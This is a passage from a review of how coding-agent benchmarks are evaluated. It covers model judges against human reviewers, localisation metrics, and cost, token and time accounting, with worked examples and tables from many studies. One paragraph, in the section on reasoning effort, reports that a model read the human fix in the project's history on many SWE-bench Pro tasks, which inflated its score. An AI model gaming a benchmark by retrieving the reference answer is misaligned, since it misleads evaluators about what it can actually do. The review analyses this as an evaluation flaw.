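| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
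| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

Two newer models have since joined the top group. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both from Anthropic's own comparison. Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the 8-point difference is not a fair measure of the two models. More effort doesn't always help, since Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than at the one below.

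Fable's score of 49.1% is an average of partial credit, not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share of patches that do so must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

The 49.1% figure is also not adjusted for a human baseline. In METR's study, maintainers turned down nearly a third of patches that their own projects had merged, and something similar may apply here. Cognition says that the reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the tasks, partly because its reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the original. Some of those human pull requests might well have scored 0. Until someone scores skilled contributors under the same rubric, it is hard to say how far 49.1% is below a human standard.

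### How well model judges agree with reviewers

FrontierCode leaves some of its judgments of code quality to a language model. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) tested how far such a judge can replace human reviewers. They first checked whether the reviewers agreed with each other. Three of the researchers each wrote a list of requirements for five bugs and used it to judge 52 patches that had passed the tests. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, unnecessary changes and requirements other than correctness. When a second person used the first one's list, agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84.

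Much of the disagreement between reviewers therefore comes from unstated standards, and a shared rubric can settle it. This supports the way Cognition builds its tasks. It also suggests that METR's maintainers turned down so many merged patches because they had no common list of standards.

For the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the human fix, and two developers corrected it. Three reviewers then used the corrected rubrics to label 115 patches for 48 bugs in Google's own code, and discussed the patches they disagreed on. All the patches had passed the test for the bug, but the reviewers found only 44 (38%) valid.

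Gemini labelled the same patches with the same rubrics. It accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones, so a benchmark that relied on its labels would have reported 55% of the patches as valid instead of 38%. Its rejections were more reliable, with only 3 of 52 wrong. Its agreement with the human verdicts had a kappa of 0.57 overall and 0.75 on the 81 patches where the reviewers had agreed from the start.

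The quality of the rubric made a large difference:

| What the judge received | Kappa with human verdicts | Valid patches that it accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric corrected by developers | 0.57 | 93% | 65% |
| Uncorrected rubric | 0.38 | 66% | 60% |
| Uncorrected rubric without a template | 0.29 | 82% | 51% |
| Human fix instead of a rubric | 0.39 | 84% | 56% |

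Developers had to correct 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. Most often they deleted requirements that a correct fix did not need, and in ten cases the draft had copied details of the human fix. Using the uncorrected drafts, the judge rejected a third of the valid patches. Overspecified tests reject valid patches for the same reason, so a rubric that a model writes from the reference patch alone can bring back the problem it was supposed to solve.

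Automatic tools that detect faults such as memory errors found these bugs, and their reports are more uniform than ordinary issues. The reviewers were experienced engineers but had not written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model by now, and a newer one may judge better, but this is uncertain because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol often disagreed about which SWE-Gym patches were wrong.

Unnecessary changes caused 9 of the 34 initial disagreements between the human reviewers and 9 of the model judge's 25 errors. Shi and colleagues propose resolving such cases by treating any patch with unnecessary changes as invalid. FrontierCode's limits on files and lines are easier to apply consistently, but a maintainer still has to decide in advance how large a reasonable fix can be.

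## What does measuring localisation add?

An agent can fail a task because it searched the wrong part of the program, or because it found the right function but wrote a bad fix. Both attempts score 0. Localisation scores distinguish them by comparing the places the agent identified or changed with the places the reference patch changes.

*XAgent* (Huynh, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which four agents chose the wrong function to edit. A matplotlib user reported that a plot stopped responding to the mouse after someone moved its slider. Moving the slider ran a function that cleared and redrew the figure. This removed the slider while it was still capturing mouse input, so the program kept waiting for input from a slider that no longer existed. The developers fixed the bug in `delaxes`, which the issue doesn't mention. The agent Refact edited `on_changed`, which the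 issue does mention, and the other three chose `set_val`, which triggers the bug in the script that reproduces it.

SWE-Llama's patch for Sphinx failed differently, because it edited the right function but left out a condition. A better search tool might have helped with the matplotlib task but not the Sphinx one.

### Precision, recall and exact match

Researchers score localisation by file, by function or by line. At any of these levels, let $G$ be the set of places that the reference patch changes and $A$ the set that the agent's patch changes. Then

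$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap G|}{|A| + |G|} .$$

Precision is the share of the places the agent changed that the reference patch also changed, and recall is the share of the places the reference patch changed that the agent also changed. F1 is high only if both are high. An exact match requires the agent and the reference patch to change the same set of places.

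Suppose the reference patch changes `a.py` and `b.py`, and the agent changes `a.py`, `c.py` and `d.py`. Only one of the agent's three files is right, so precision is 1/3. The agent changed one of the two reference files, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Other patches for the same task would score as follows:

| Files the agent changes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
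| a, c, d | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 | no |
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | no |
| a, b, c, d | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | no |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |

The patch that changes only `a.py` and the patch that changes all four files have the same F1, but the first has lower recall because it is incomplete, and the second has lower precision because it edits two files too many.

Localisation scores fall as they are measured at finer levels of the code. On SWE-bench Lite, XAgent's patches had an F1 of 86.6% for files and 72.8% for functions. Function scores also leave out tasks whose reference patch changes no existing function. For this reason, He and Roy (2026) excluded 26 of Lite's 300 tasks from their function scores in *SWE-Adept*.

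### Ranked lists and final patches

Some systems have a separate search stage that ranks the places that may need changing, from most to least likely. The usual score for such a list is accuracy at $k$, the share of tasks for which the first $k$ entries include every place in the reference patch. If the list in the example were `a.py`, `c.py`, `b.py`, it would fail at $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ and succeed at $k = 3$. At $k = 1$, no list can succeed on a task whose reference patch changes two files.

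Most agents search and edit in one continuous process and never produce a list of locations. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, researchers in that case take the locations from the final patch. This works for any submission whose patches are public, even without access to the agent.

Wrong guesses in a search stage's top five don't lower its score as long as the right places are among them, but every unnecessary edit in a final patch lowers precision. SWE-agent's function F1 of 69.0% in Huynh and colleagues' analysis of final patches is therefore not comparable with its function accuracy at 5 of 78.6% in He and Roy's experiments, which also used a different Claude model.

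Some earlier studies counted a final patch as correctly localised if it edited every reference location, no matter what else it edited. Huynh and colleagues object that this rewards patches that change too much. Refact had the highest recall of the ten systems they compared, at 77.9% for functions, but its patches matched the reference locations exactly on only 142 of the 300 tasks, compared with 181 for XAgent. Measuring precision is useful even for patches that pass, since maintainers may object to unnecessary changes.

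### Does better localisation raise the resolved rate?

The clearest way to find out is to change the search stage and keep the repair stage fixed. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this on Verified with six search methods. Its own method, RepoMem, lets the agent search up to 7,000 earlier commits and read summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. For all six, the repair stage of Agentless took the suspected locations, wrote ten candidate patches and used tests to choose one.

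| Search method | File accuracy at 5 | Resolved rate | Resolved rate divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed | 54.3% | 26.8% | 0.49 |
| Agentless | 71.4% | 36.2% | 0.51 |
| LocAgent | 71.6% | 37.0% | 0.52 |
| RepoMem, summaries only | 72.8% | 37.6% | 0.52 |
| RepoMem, past commits only | 74.3% | 38.8% | 0.52 |
| RepoMem, both | 76.5% | 40.4% | 0.53 |

The resolved rate rises with accuracy and stays close to half of it. Much of the range comes from CodeRankEmbed, which ranks code by its similarity to the issue and doesn't explore the repository. The other five methods differ by only about 5 points in accuracy and 4 in resolved rate.

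The same table also shows that finding the right files is often not enough to resolve a task. With the full version of RepoMem, the top five search results included every file that needed to change for 76.5% of tasks, but the system resolved only 40.4%. At least 36.1% of tasks therefore failed even though the search had found all the right files, and these account for at least 60% of all failures.

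*IssueExec* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also replaces only the search stage of Agentless. It finds existing tests that resemble the issue, runs them and looks for the fault in the code they execute. On SWE-bench Lite, this raised the resolved rate from 32.00% (96 of 300 tasks) to 37.67% (113 tasks).

With GPT-4o, recall among the first three files was about 78% for both methods, so the improvement did not come from finding more of the right files. IssueExec more often ranked the right file first (70.1% against 59.5%) and was better at finding the right functions, raising recall among the first five from 47.3% to 55.7%. Measuring only recall among the first three files would have shown no benefit.

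Both experiments used models from 2024. Wang, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Liu, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He and Roy tested newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their system, SWE-Adept, has one agent for searching and another for repair, so they could exchange each for the corresponding part of SWE-agent. The results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

| Search | Repair | Lite | Pro, 200 tasks |
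|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | SWE-agent | 66.0% | 39.5% |
| SWE-Adept | SWE-agent | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent | SWE-Adept | 69.0% | 43.3% |
| SWE-Adept | SWE-Adept | 71.3% | 45.0% |

SWE-Adept's search scored higher than SWE-agent's on function accuracy at 5, by 9.2 points on Lite and 8.3 on Pro. Swapping only the search changed the resolved rate by just 2.3 to 2.7 points on Lite and 1.7 to 2.0 on Pro. IssueExec gained more than twice as much on Lite from a similar improvement in finding functions. This suggests that better localisation helps newer models less, although 2.3 points on Lite is only seven tasks and He and Roy averaged just two runs.

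SWE-Adept had little left to gain from finding the right files. On Lite, its first three files included all the right ones for 97.0% of tasks, and so for at least 90% of the tasks it failed. On Pro, the figures were 85.8% and at least 74%.

Comparisons between whole systems overstate the importance of localisation, because systems that are better at finding code tend to be better at repairing it too. Mini-SWE-agent had a function accuracy of 75.9% on Lite and resolved 64.2%, while SWE-Adept had 87.8% and resolved 71.3%. That is a difference of about 0.6 points of resolved rate per point of accuracy, roughly twice the effect of changing only the search.

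XAgent's results have the same weakness as evidence. It had the highest function F1 of the ten systems on Lite, 72.8%, and also the highest resolved rate, 62.0%:

| System | Function F1 | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|
| XAgent | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| ExpeRepair | 70.7% | 60.3% |
| SWE-agent | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| Refact | 67.7% | 60.0% |
| OrcaLoca | 64.8% | 41.0% |
| KGCompass | 63.3% | 46.0% |
| Composio | 61.8% | 41.0% |
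| Moatless | 51.2% | 39.0% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 41.7% |
| CodeFuse | 27.7% | 44.0% |

The top four systems lead on both measures, but they also used newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, while most of the others used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other six show no clear relationship between the two measures. For example, CodeFuse had less than half of OrcaLoca's F1 but resolved more tasks.

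### Agents that find the right code and still fail

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do before they fail, using 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses. The tasks came from Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers compared three things from each trajectory with the reference patch: the files that the agent opened, the functions it saw and the functions it edited.

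They then assigned every failed attempt to the first step at which recall fell below one half. An agent that opened too few of the right files had a search failure. If it opened the files but did not see the right functions, it had a reading failure. If it saw the functions but edited others, it chose the wrong target. In all remaining cases it edited at least half of the right functions and still failed the tests. With SWE-agent as the harness, the failures divided as follows:

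| Model and benchmark | Failures | Search | Reading | Wrong target | Right functions, failed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Verified | 163 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, Verified | 187 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Verified | 253 | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench | 208 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench | 261 | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |

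With the five stronger models on Verified, SWE-agent and OpenHands had edited the right functions in 60 to 69% of their failures. Kim and colleagues conclude that localisation alone cannot explain why capable models fail.

That holds for Verified but much less for PolyBench, where 60% of GPT-5's failures are search and reading failures. Verified may make localisation look unusually easy, because models often know its projects well enough to name the right file without seeing the code. The harness matters too. In Live-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, Qwen3-Coder-480B edited the right functions in just 39.5% of its failures on Verified.

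The figure of 60 to 69% also includes some localisation failures, because an agent that edits only one of two required functions still meets the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers GPT-5's share from 68.1% to 55.8%. Kim and colleagues also sorted these failures by cause, and classed about a fifth of GPT-5's as edits to the wrong function in the right file. Excluding those would lower its share at the 0.5 threshold to about 54%.

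Other failures in this group may be correct patches that failed an overspecified test, since these also count as bad patches in the right place. Nobody has applied looser tests to the patches in this study, so the number of such cases is unknown.

Kim and colleagues found that the most common cause of the 914 failures in this group, accounting for 39.7% of them, was that the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. Usually it edited a relevant file at least three times and none of those edits survived in the final patch. In 97 cases, an earlier edit shared more than half of its tokens with the reference patch, but the agent later overwrote or damaged it. Five of these edits were identical to the reference patch, and all five passed the tests when the researchers submitted them. Another 33% of the failures had the right location but the wrong logic.

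One experiment estimates the value of localisation more directly. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, the harness told it that the file was relevant. GPT-5 received this confirmation on 490 of the 500 tasks, and it raised the resolved rate from 66.0% to 70.6%. GPT-5 therefore opened at least one of the right files on almost every task, but confirming this helped it solve only a small share of the tasks it had been failing. The harness did not identify relevant files that GPT-5 never opened.

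Users don't have a reference patch from which to produce such messages. Kim and colleagues therefore tried confirming any file that at least three of the other six models had opened on the same task. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved. The net gain of 3.0 points could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). About half of the confirmed files were not in the reference patch.

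### When a correct fix is somewhere else

A fault can often be repaired in more than one place, but all these scores treat the reference patch as the right answer. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Checkmk, a monitoring program. A developer had replaced `None` with an empty list to represent missing information about a network link. A later check treated the empty list as real information and reported the link as down. The fix restored `None`. A patch that made the later check ignore empty lists might also have worked, but it would have scored zero for localisation.

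A localisation score can thus penalise a correct patch, just as an overspecified test can.

Kim and colleagues reply that correct fixes usually change the same parts of the code. They compared the successful patches for 350 tasks that at least two models had solved, and in 93.7% of these tasks all the patches changed exactly the same functions. They also report that the patches for a task always shared at least one function, but this cannot be right, because they found that the patches changed entirely different files in 0.6% of the tasks.

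The 93.7% probably overstates the agreement among all correct fixes. Tasks that several models solve tend to be easy, with an obvious place for the fix. Only patches that passed the tests were compared, and overspecified tests may have rejected correct fixes in other places. Models trained on similar code may also tend to put their fixes in the same places.

Passing patches sometimes differ from the reference. Kim and colleagues found that 8.6% of resolved attempts had edited fewer than 80% of the reference functions. Of ten they examined that had edited none of those functions, some had fixed the fault through entirely different code. Passing patches fall short of an exact match more often. Refact resolved 180 tasks but matched the reference locations on only 142, so at least 38 of its passing patches (21%) did not match. Some of those patches may have made the right change along with unnecessary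 ones.

One remedy is to use localisation only to diagnose failed attempts, as Kim and colleagues do, so that a passing patch is not penalised for changing code in an unexpected place. The diagnosis can still be wrong when a failed patch tried a reasonable alternative.

Another remedy is to score what the agent read. An agent that reads the function that the reference patch changes, but decides to repair its caller, has still found the relevant code. Recall is the useful measure here because it often makes sense to read related code that needs no change. But an agent could get perfect recall by opening every file. In SWE-agent, the models opened an average of 8.2 files per task, while the reference patches changed an average of 1.4.

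A benchmark could also accept more locations. Kim and colleagues added the direct callers and callees of each changed function, along with their files, which made the set of reference files almost 12 times as large. Average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and nearly all failures were then classified as search failures. This happened because the researchers required agents to open the added files instead of just allowing it.

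Treating each valid fix as a separate answer avoids that problem. If $G_1, G_2, \dots$ are the sets of places that different correct fixes change, the agent's score can be its best match:

$$F_1^{*} = \max_j \frac{2\,|A \cap G_j|}{|A| + |G_j|} .$$

In the earlier example, suppose a second correct fix changes `c.py` and `d.py`. The agent that changed `a.py`, `c.py` and `d.py` has an F1 of 0.4 against the first fix and 0.8 against the second, so it gets the higher score, 0.8. Correct alternative fixes are hard to collect. Other agents' patches that pass the tests are easy to get, but some are wrong, so someone has to check them.

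Shi, Zeng and colleagues gave models the change that had introduced a fault and asked them to name the lines responsible, without asking for a fix. They selected 83 faults that came from a known earlier change. For the answer key, an agent proposed the responsible lines for each fault, and two master's students reviewed and corrected them.

On average across three harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol named at least one correct line for 44.2% of the faults and exactly the correct set for 19.3%, with a line F1 of 32.3%. In separate runs, it repaired 65.9% of the same faults. More reasoning effort raised the repair rate from 59.0% to 67.1%, while line F1 fell from 33.7% to 31.9%.

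The repair runs included a description of the symptoms and the localisation runs did not, so the results do not show that the model repaired faults it could not locate. Exact match is also a strict standard for these faults, because 13 of the 83 have eleven or more responsible lines.

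## What do cost, tokens and time add?

A fix that cost ten cents and one that cost ten dollars count the same in the resolved rate. The difference matters to a team that wants to run an agent on hundreds of issues. It also matters when comparing agents, because a higher score may come from a bigger budget rather than a better model or harness.

### From tokens to a bill

AI companies usually charge by the token. Input tokens are what the model reads, such as the issue, the files it opens and the results of its commands. Output tokens are what it writes, including its reasoning. An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a command, then the harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation.

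The model rereads the whole conversation every turn, so input grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds $c$ tokens, an attempt with $n$ turns has a total input of about

$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2} .$$

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the full history is sent to the model every turn, 30 turns use 465,000 input tokens and 60 turns use 1.83 million, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the input. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that agents used less input when they could act through Python instead of only a command line, mainly because they needed fewer turns.

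Caching makes the rereading cheaper. The company stores the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. Suppose an attempt has $O$ output tokens and $I$ input tokens, of which $R$ come from the cache and $W$ enter it for the first time. Each type has its own price $p$ per token. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of the attempt as

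$$C = (I-R-W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O .$$

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports experiments with Anthropic's models in which reading a token from the cache cost 10% of the normal input price and writing one to it cost 125%.

Running time is how long an attempt takes. It includes the model's own processing and the commands that the agent runs, such as tests.

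### Cost per resolved task

Cost per attempt is total spending divided by the number of attempts. Cost per resolved task is the same total, failures included, divided by the number of tasks resolved. Here are two invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 70 | 75 |
| Total cost | $100 | $300 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Cost per resolved task | $1.43 | $4.00 |

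A team that chooses B over A pays $200 more and gets five more resolved tasks, so each extra task costs $40, compared with B's average of $4.00. The $40 may still be a bargain if a developer would otherwise spend an hour on each one.

The $40 is much less certain than the two averages because it depends on a difference of only five tasks. If B's true lead were two tasks, each extra task would cost $100, and if it were ten, each would cost $20.

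A team could also run A on everything and B only on the 30 tasks that A failed. If B costs its usual $3 per task, the total is $190, and the two agents together resolve at least as many tasks as B alone. But the team would have to know which of A's patches were wrong, and it has no hidden tests to check them with.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no cheaper agent resolves at least as many tasks. A and B are both on it. An agent that resolved 68 tasks for $150 would not be on it, because A resolves more tasks for less money. The best choice among agents on the frontier depends on how much an extra resolved task is worth to the buyer.

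Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs of different agents on 48 tasks from a small subset of Verified. The most accurate run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks (14.6 percentage points), so each extra task the first run solved cost about $19.50. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference in accuracy between these two runs was not statistically significant, and neither were three of the four differences between neighbouring runs on the frontier. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of 35 such differences between neighbouring runs were not significant.

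This is weak evidence that the cheap agent is as good as the leader. In simulations with 48 tasks, the true gap had to be 20.7 points to be detected 80% of the time. Seven tasks is still the natural estimate of the gap, though it is probably a little too high, since the best of 34 runs likely scored highest partly by luck.

Measuring the frontier is expensive, with all 34 runs on all 48 tasks costing $5,399.89. Srinivasan and Menzies used the recorded results to simulate a cheaper procedure, which tests every agent on a few tasks, drops the worse half and repeats. For $353.62, it usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, which is a lenient target on such a small benchmark. Even with a quarter of the full budget, the procedure picked the actual best in only 60.5% of cases.

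*BeyondSWE* (2026) found several expensive combinations of model and harness that cheaper ones matched or beat. On *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a set of 119 tasks in scientific software, the choice is less clear because Claude Opus 5 resolved 47.9% of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 40.3% with much shorter outputs.

### Scoring under a fixed budget

Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, combined accuracy and resource use in a single score. They set a limit per task and plotted the share of tasks that an agent resolves within each possible budget up to that limit. The score is the average height of this curve. If $c_i$ is what the agent used on task $i$, $B$ is the limit and $s_i$ is 1 for a resolved task and 0 otherwise, this works out as

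$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{c_i}{B}\right) .$$

There are four scores, with limits of 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of the model's time and 30 minutes of local computing time. A task that the agent resolves using a quarter of a score's limit earns 0.75 on that score.

Fan and colleagues tested five harnesses with three small or older models on 50 tasks from Verified. The results with Qwen3-32B were:

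| Harness | Resolved rate | Token score | Money score | Model-time score | Computing-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48% | 46.7% | 47.1% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| OpenHands | 34% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| SWE-agent | 28% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 27.7% |
| Agentless-Mini | 28% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 27.2% | 28.0% |

Agentless ranks first on tokens and cost but third on both measures of time. Testing its many candidate patches took an average of 728 seconds of local computing per task. The researchers had switched off parallel processing, so running those tests in parallel would shorten the wait.

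The model's time is an estimate, because real delays depend on the network and the company's hardware. Fan and colleagues fitted a formula to about half a million calls to GPT-4o-mini and applied it to every model:

$$\text{seconds per call} = 1.457 + 0.00004266 \times \text{input tokens} + 0.004999 \times \text{output tokens} .$$

An output token thus takes about 117 times as long as an input token. This makes harnesses comparable, but it removes real differences in speed between models.

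The scores also ignore what an agent spends on tasks it fails, since $s_i$ is 0 for those. An agent that gives up after one turn and an agent that searches for an hour lose the same amount. Cost per resolved task does include this spending. If an agent resolves a share $p$ of its tasks, with an average cost of $c_s$ for a success and $c_f$ for a failure, then

$$\text{cost per resolved task} = c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f .$$

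SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini resolved 10% of the tasks, or nine failures for every success. It used 1.9 million tokens on an average success and 8.9 million on an average failure, which comes to about 82 million tokens per resolved task. Failures account for 98% of that. With Qwen3-32B, SWE-agent used about 1.7 million tokens per resolved task.

Fan and colleagues report that failed attempts used over four times the resources of successful ones, but that figure comes from a single pairing of agent and model, which had only five successes. Failed attempts used 13 times as many tokens as successful ones for AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o-mini, but only 1.4 times as many for SWE-agent with Qwen3-32B. The ratio was between 1.1 and 1.5 for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps and so can't keep searching when it is stuck. Harder tasks also tend to use more resources whether or not the agent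 succeeds, which would raise the ratio even if failure itself had no effect.

### Token use and success on the same task

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands harness. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers examined in detail, rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, although cached text has the lowest price per token.

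Token use on the same task varied by up to thirty times between runs. On average, the most expensive of an agent's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking of models by token use was similar on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed.

Neither people nor models can easily predict how many tokens a task will use. About 11% of the tasks that annotators estimated would take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they put under 15 minutes. The agents' advance estimates of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and were usually too low.

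Bai and colleagues tested whether more expensive runs succeed more often by ranking each agent's four runs on a task by cost. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In summary they say that accuracy peaks at intermediate cost, and in one place that it falls at the highest cost, but in their detailed results they describe a plateau.

Even if the resolved rate clearly fell as spending rose, that would not show that a larger budget harms an agent. Spending in these runs depended on how long the agent kept working, and an agent in trouble tends to work longer. For example, one run might open the right file first and finish in 20 turns, while another starts in the wrong file, tries several fixes and gives up after 80. The second run would cost more because it was going badly, and stopping it after 20 turns would save money without producing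 a fix.

To measure the effect of spending, researchers have to set it themselves and keep everything else the same. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) came close in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varying the reasoning effort of eight models on the same tasks with the same harness. The models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, with five gains and eight losses. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The researchers ran each Terminal-Bench task only once per effort level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as expected by chance.

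On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every reasoning effort level, raising the effort from low to extra-high increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and nearly doubled the number of model calls. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls on average, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much on tasks it solved in both settings.

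Some of the benefit of higher effort on Pro came from reading the human fix in the project's history. With that history available, GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A graph of accuracy against cost can therefore exaggerate how much more reasoning improves accuracy.

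Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check shows that the attempt failed. This strategy matched or beat always using the highest effort on every benchmark. However, it gives the agent several attempts and a reliable way to recognise the successful one, the same advantage that makes pass@k optimistic.

### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Weinberger and Hozez tested tools that shorten what a coding agent reads. They ran Claude Code on 103 tasks with and without each tool and compared the actual bills. The most aggressive compressor, RTK-ML, removed 38.4% of the tokens in command output, but the bill rose by 6.8% (95% interval 2.8 to 11.3%).

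The output of commands and tests accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save only about 1.3% of the total. Most of the money went on text that the compressor did not touch, such as the harness's instructions. The average number of turns also rose from 4.46 to 4.69, and the model has to process all of that text again on every extra turn.

The experiment does not show that removing the tokens caused the increase. RTK-ML also reorders search results and adds hints about which files to read, and on 87 of the 100 tasks in one part of the study it removed almost nothing. The tasks were also short and easy, with success rates above 96%. Runs on SWE-bench Pro have far more turns, so command output probably makes up a larger share of their cost and a good compressor might save more.

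Other results support this. *FlowPlan* (2026) found that methods that removed whole exchanges between the agent and its tools saved more than methods that shortened the text but needed extra model calls to do so. OpenHands used the most tokens of the seven frameworks compared in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), but caching reduced their cost.

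Cost per attempt can also mislead because cheaper attempts may succeed less often. In a smaller experiment by Weinberger and Hozez, a model attempted each of 29 tasks once. Compressed text made attempts 17% cheaper, but the model resolved only two tasks instead of five, so each resolved task cost 2.08 times as much. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.25$).

### What the cost figures leave out

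A cost figure goes out of date when prices change. OpenAI cut o3's price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, so the same run then cost a fifth as much. Some published figures are also wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one run and got $41.76 instead of the published $489.29, which appears to include cached tokens twice. Publishing token counts by type lets others recalculate the cost at current prices.

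The choice of tasks also affects measured cost. In the same study, tasks that agents solved in fewer than 30% of runs cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. An evaluator who tests only the medium tasks, because they distinguish agents best, would underestimate the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

Harnesses can change the cost even more than they change the resolved rate. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the cost of a merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, with the same model, feature and review. A harness's limits also affect both cost and score. *Reference Tables*, by the software company nilenso, analyses recorded runs on 730 Pro tasks. GPT-5 met an error or a limit, such as a timeout or a full context window, in 292 runs, compared with 87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 submitted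 no patch in 107 runs. Its lower median number of steps, 53 against 78 for Sonnet 4.5, is therefore not purely a sign of efficiency.

Cost also depends on the code the agent works on. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code the same 33 tasks in tidy and messy versions of the same programs. It passed equally often on both, but used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on the tidy versions. This effect is small compared with the differences between harnesses. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure tidiness.

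The largest omission is usually people's time. None of the bills in these studies includes the work of reading a patch or dealing with a bad one. Suppose that reviewing each patch from agents A and B takes $15 of a developer's time, and that each failed patch takes another $20:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $100 | $300 |
| Review of 100 patches | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Extra work on failed patches | $600 | $500 |
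| Total | $2,200 | $2,300 |
| Cost per resolved task | $31.43 | $30.67 |

B is now slightly cheaper per resolved task, and each of its five extra successes costs $20 instead of $40. An agent that is cheap to run can easily be the more expensive choice if its mistakes take a long time to find. For this reason, *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes measuring the tokens and human attention that a team spends per accepted change.

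Cost per resolved task also counts every patch that passes the tests as a success. In METR's review, maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' passing patches. At that rate, a patch that maintainers would merge costs about two and a half times as much as one that passes, excluding the cost of review.

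## What do partial results and the agent's recorded steps add?

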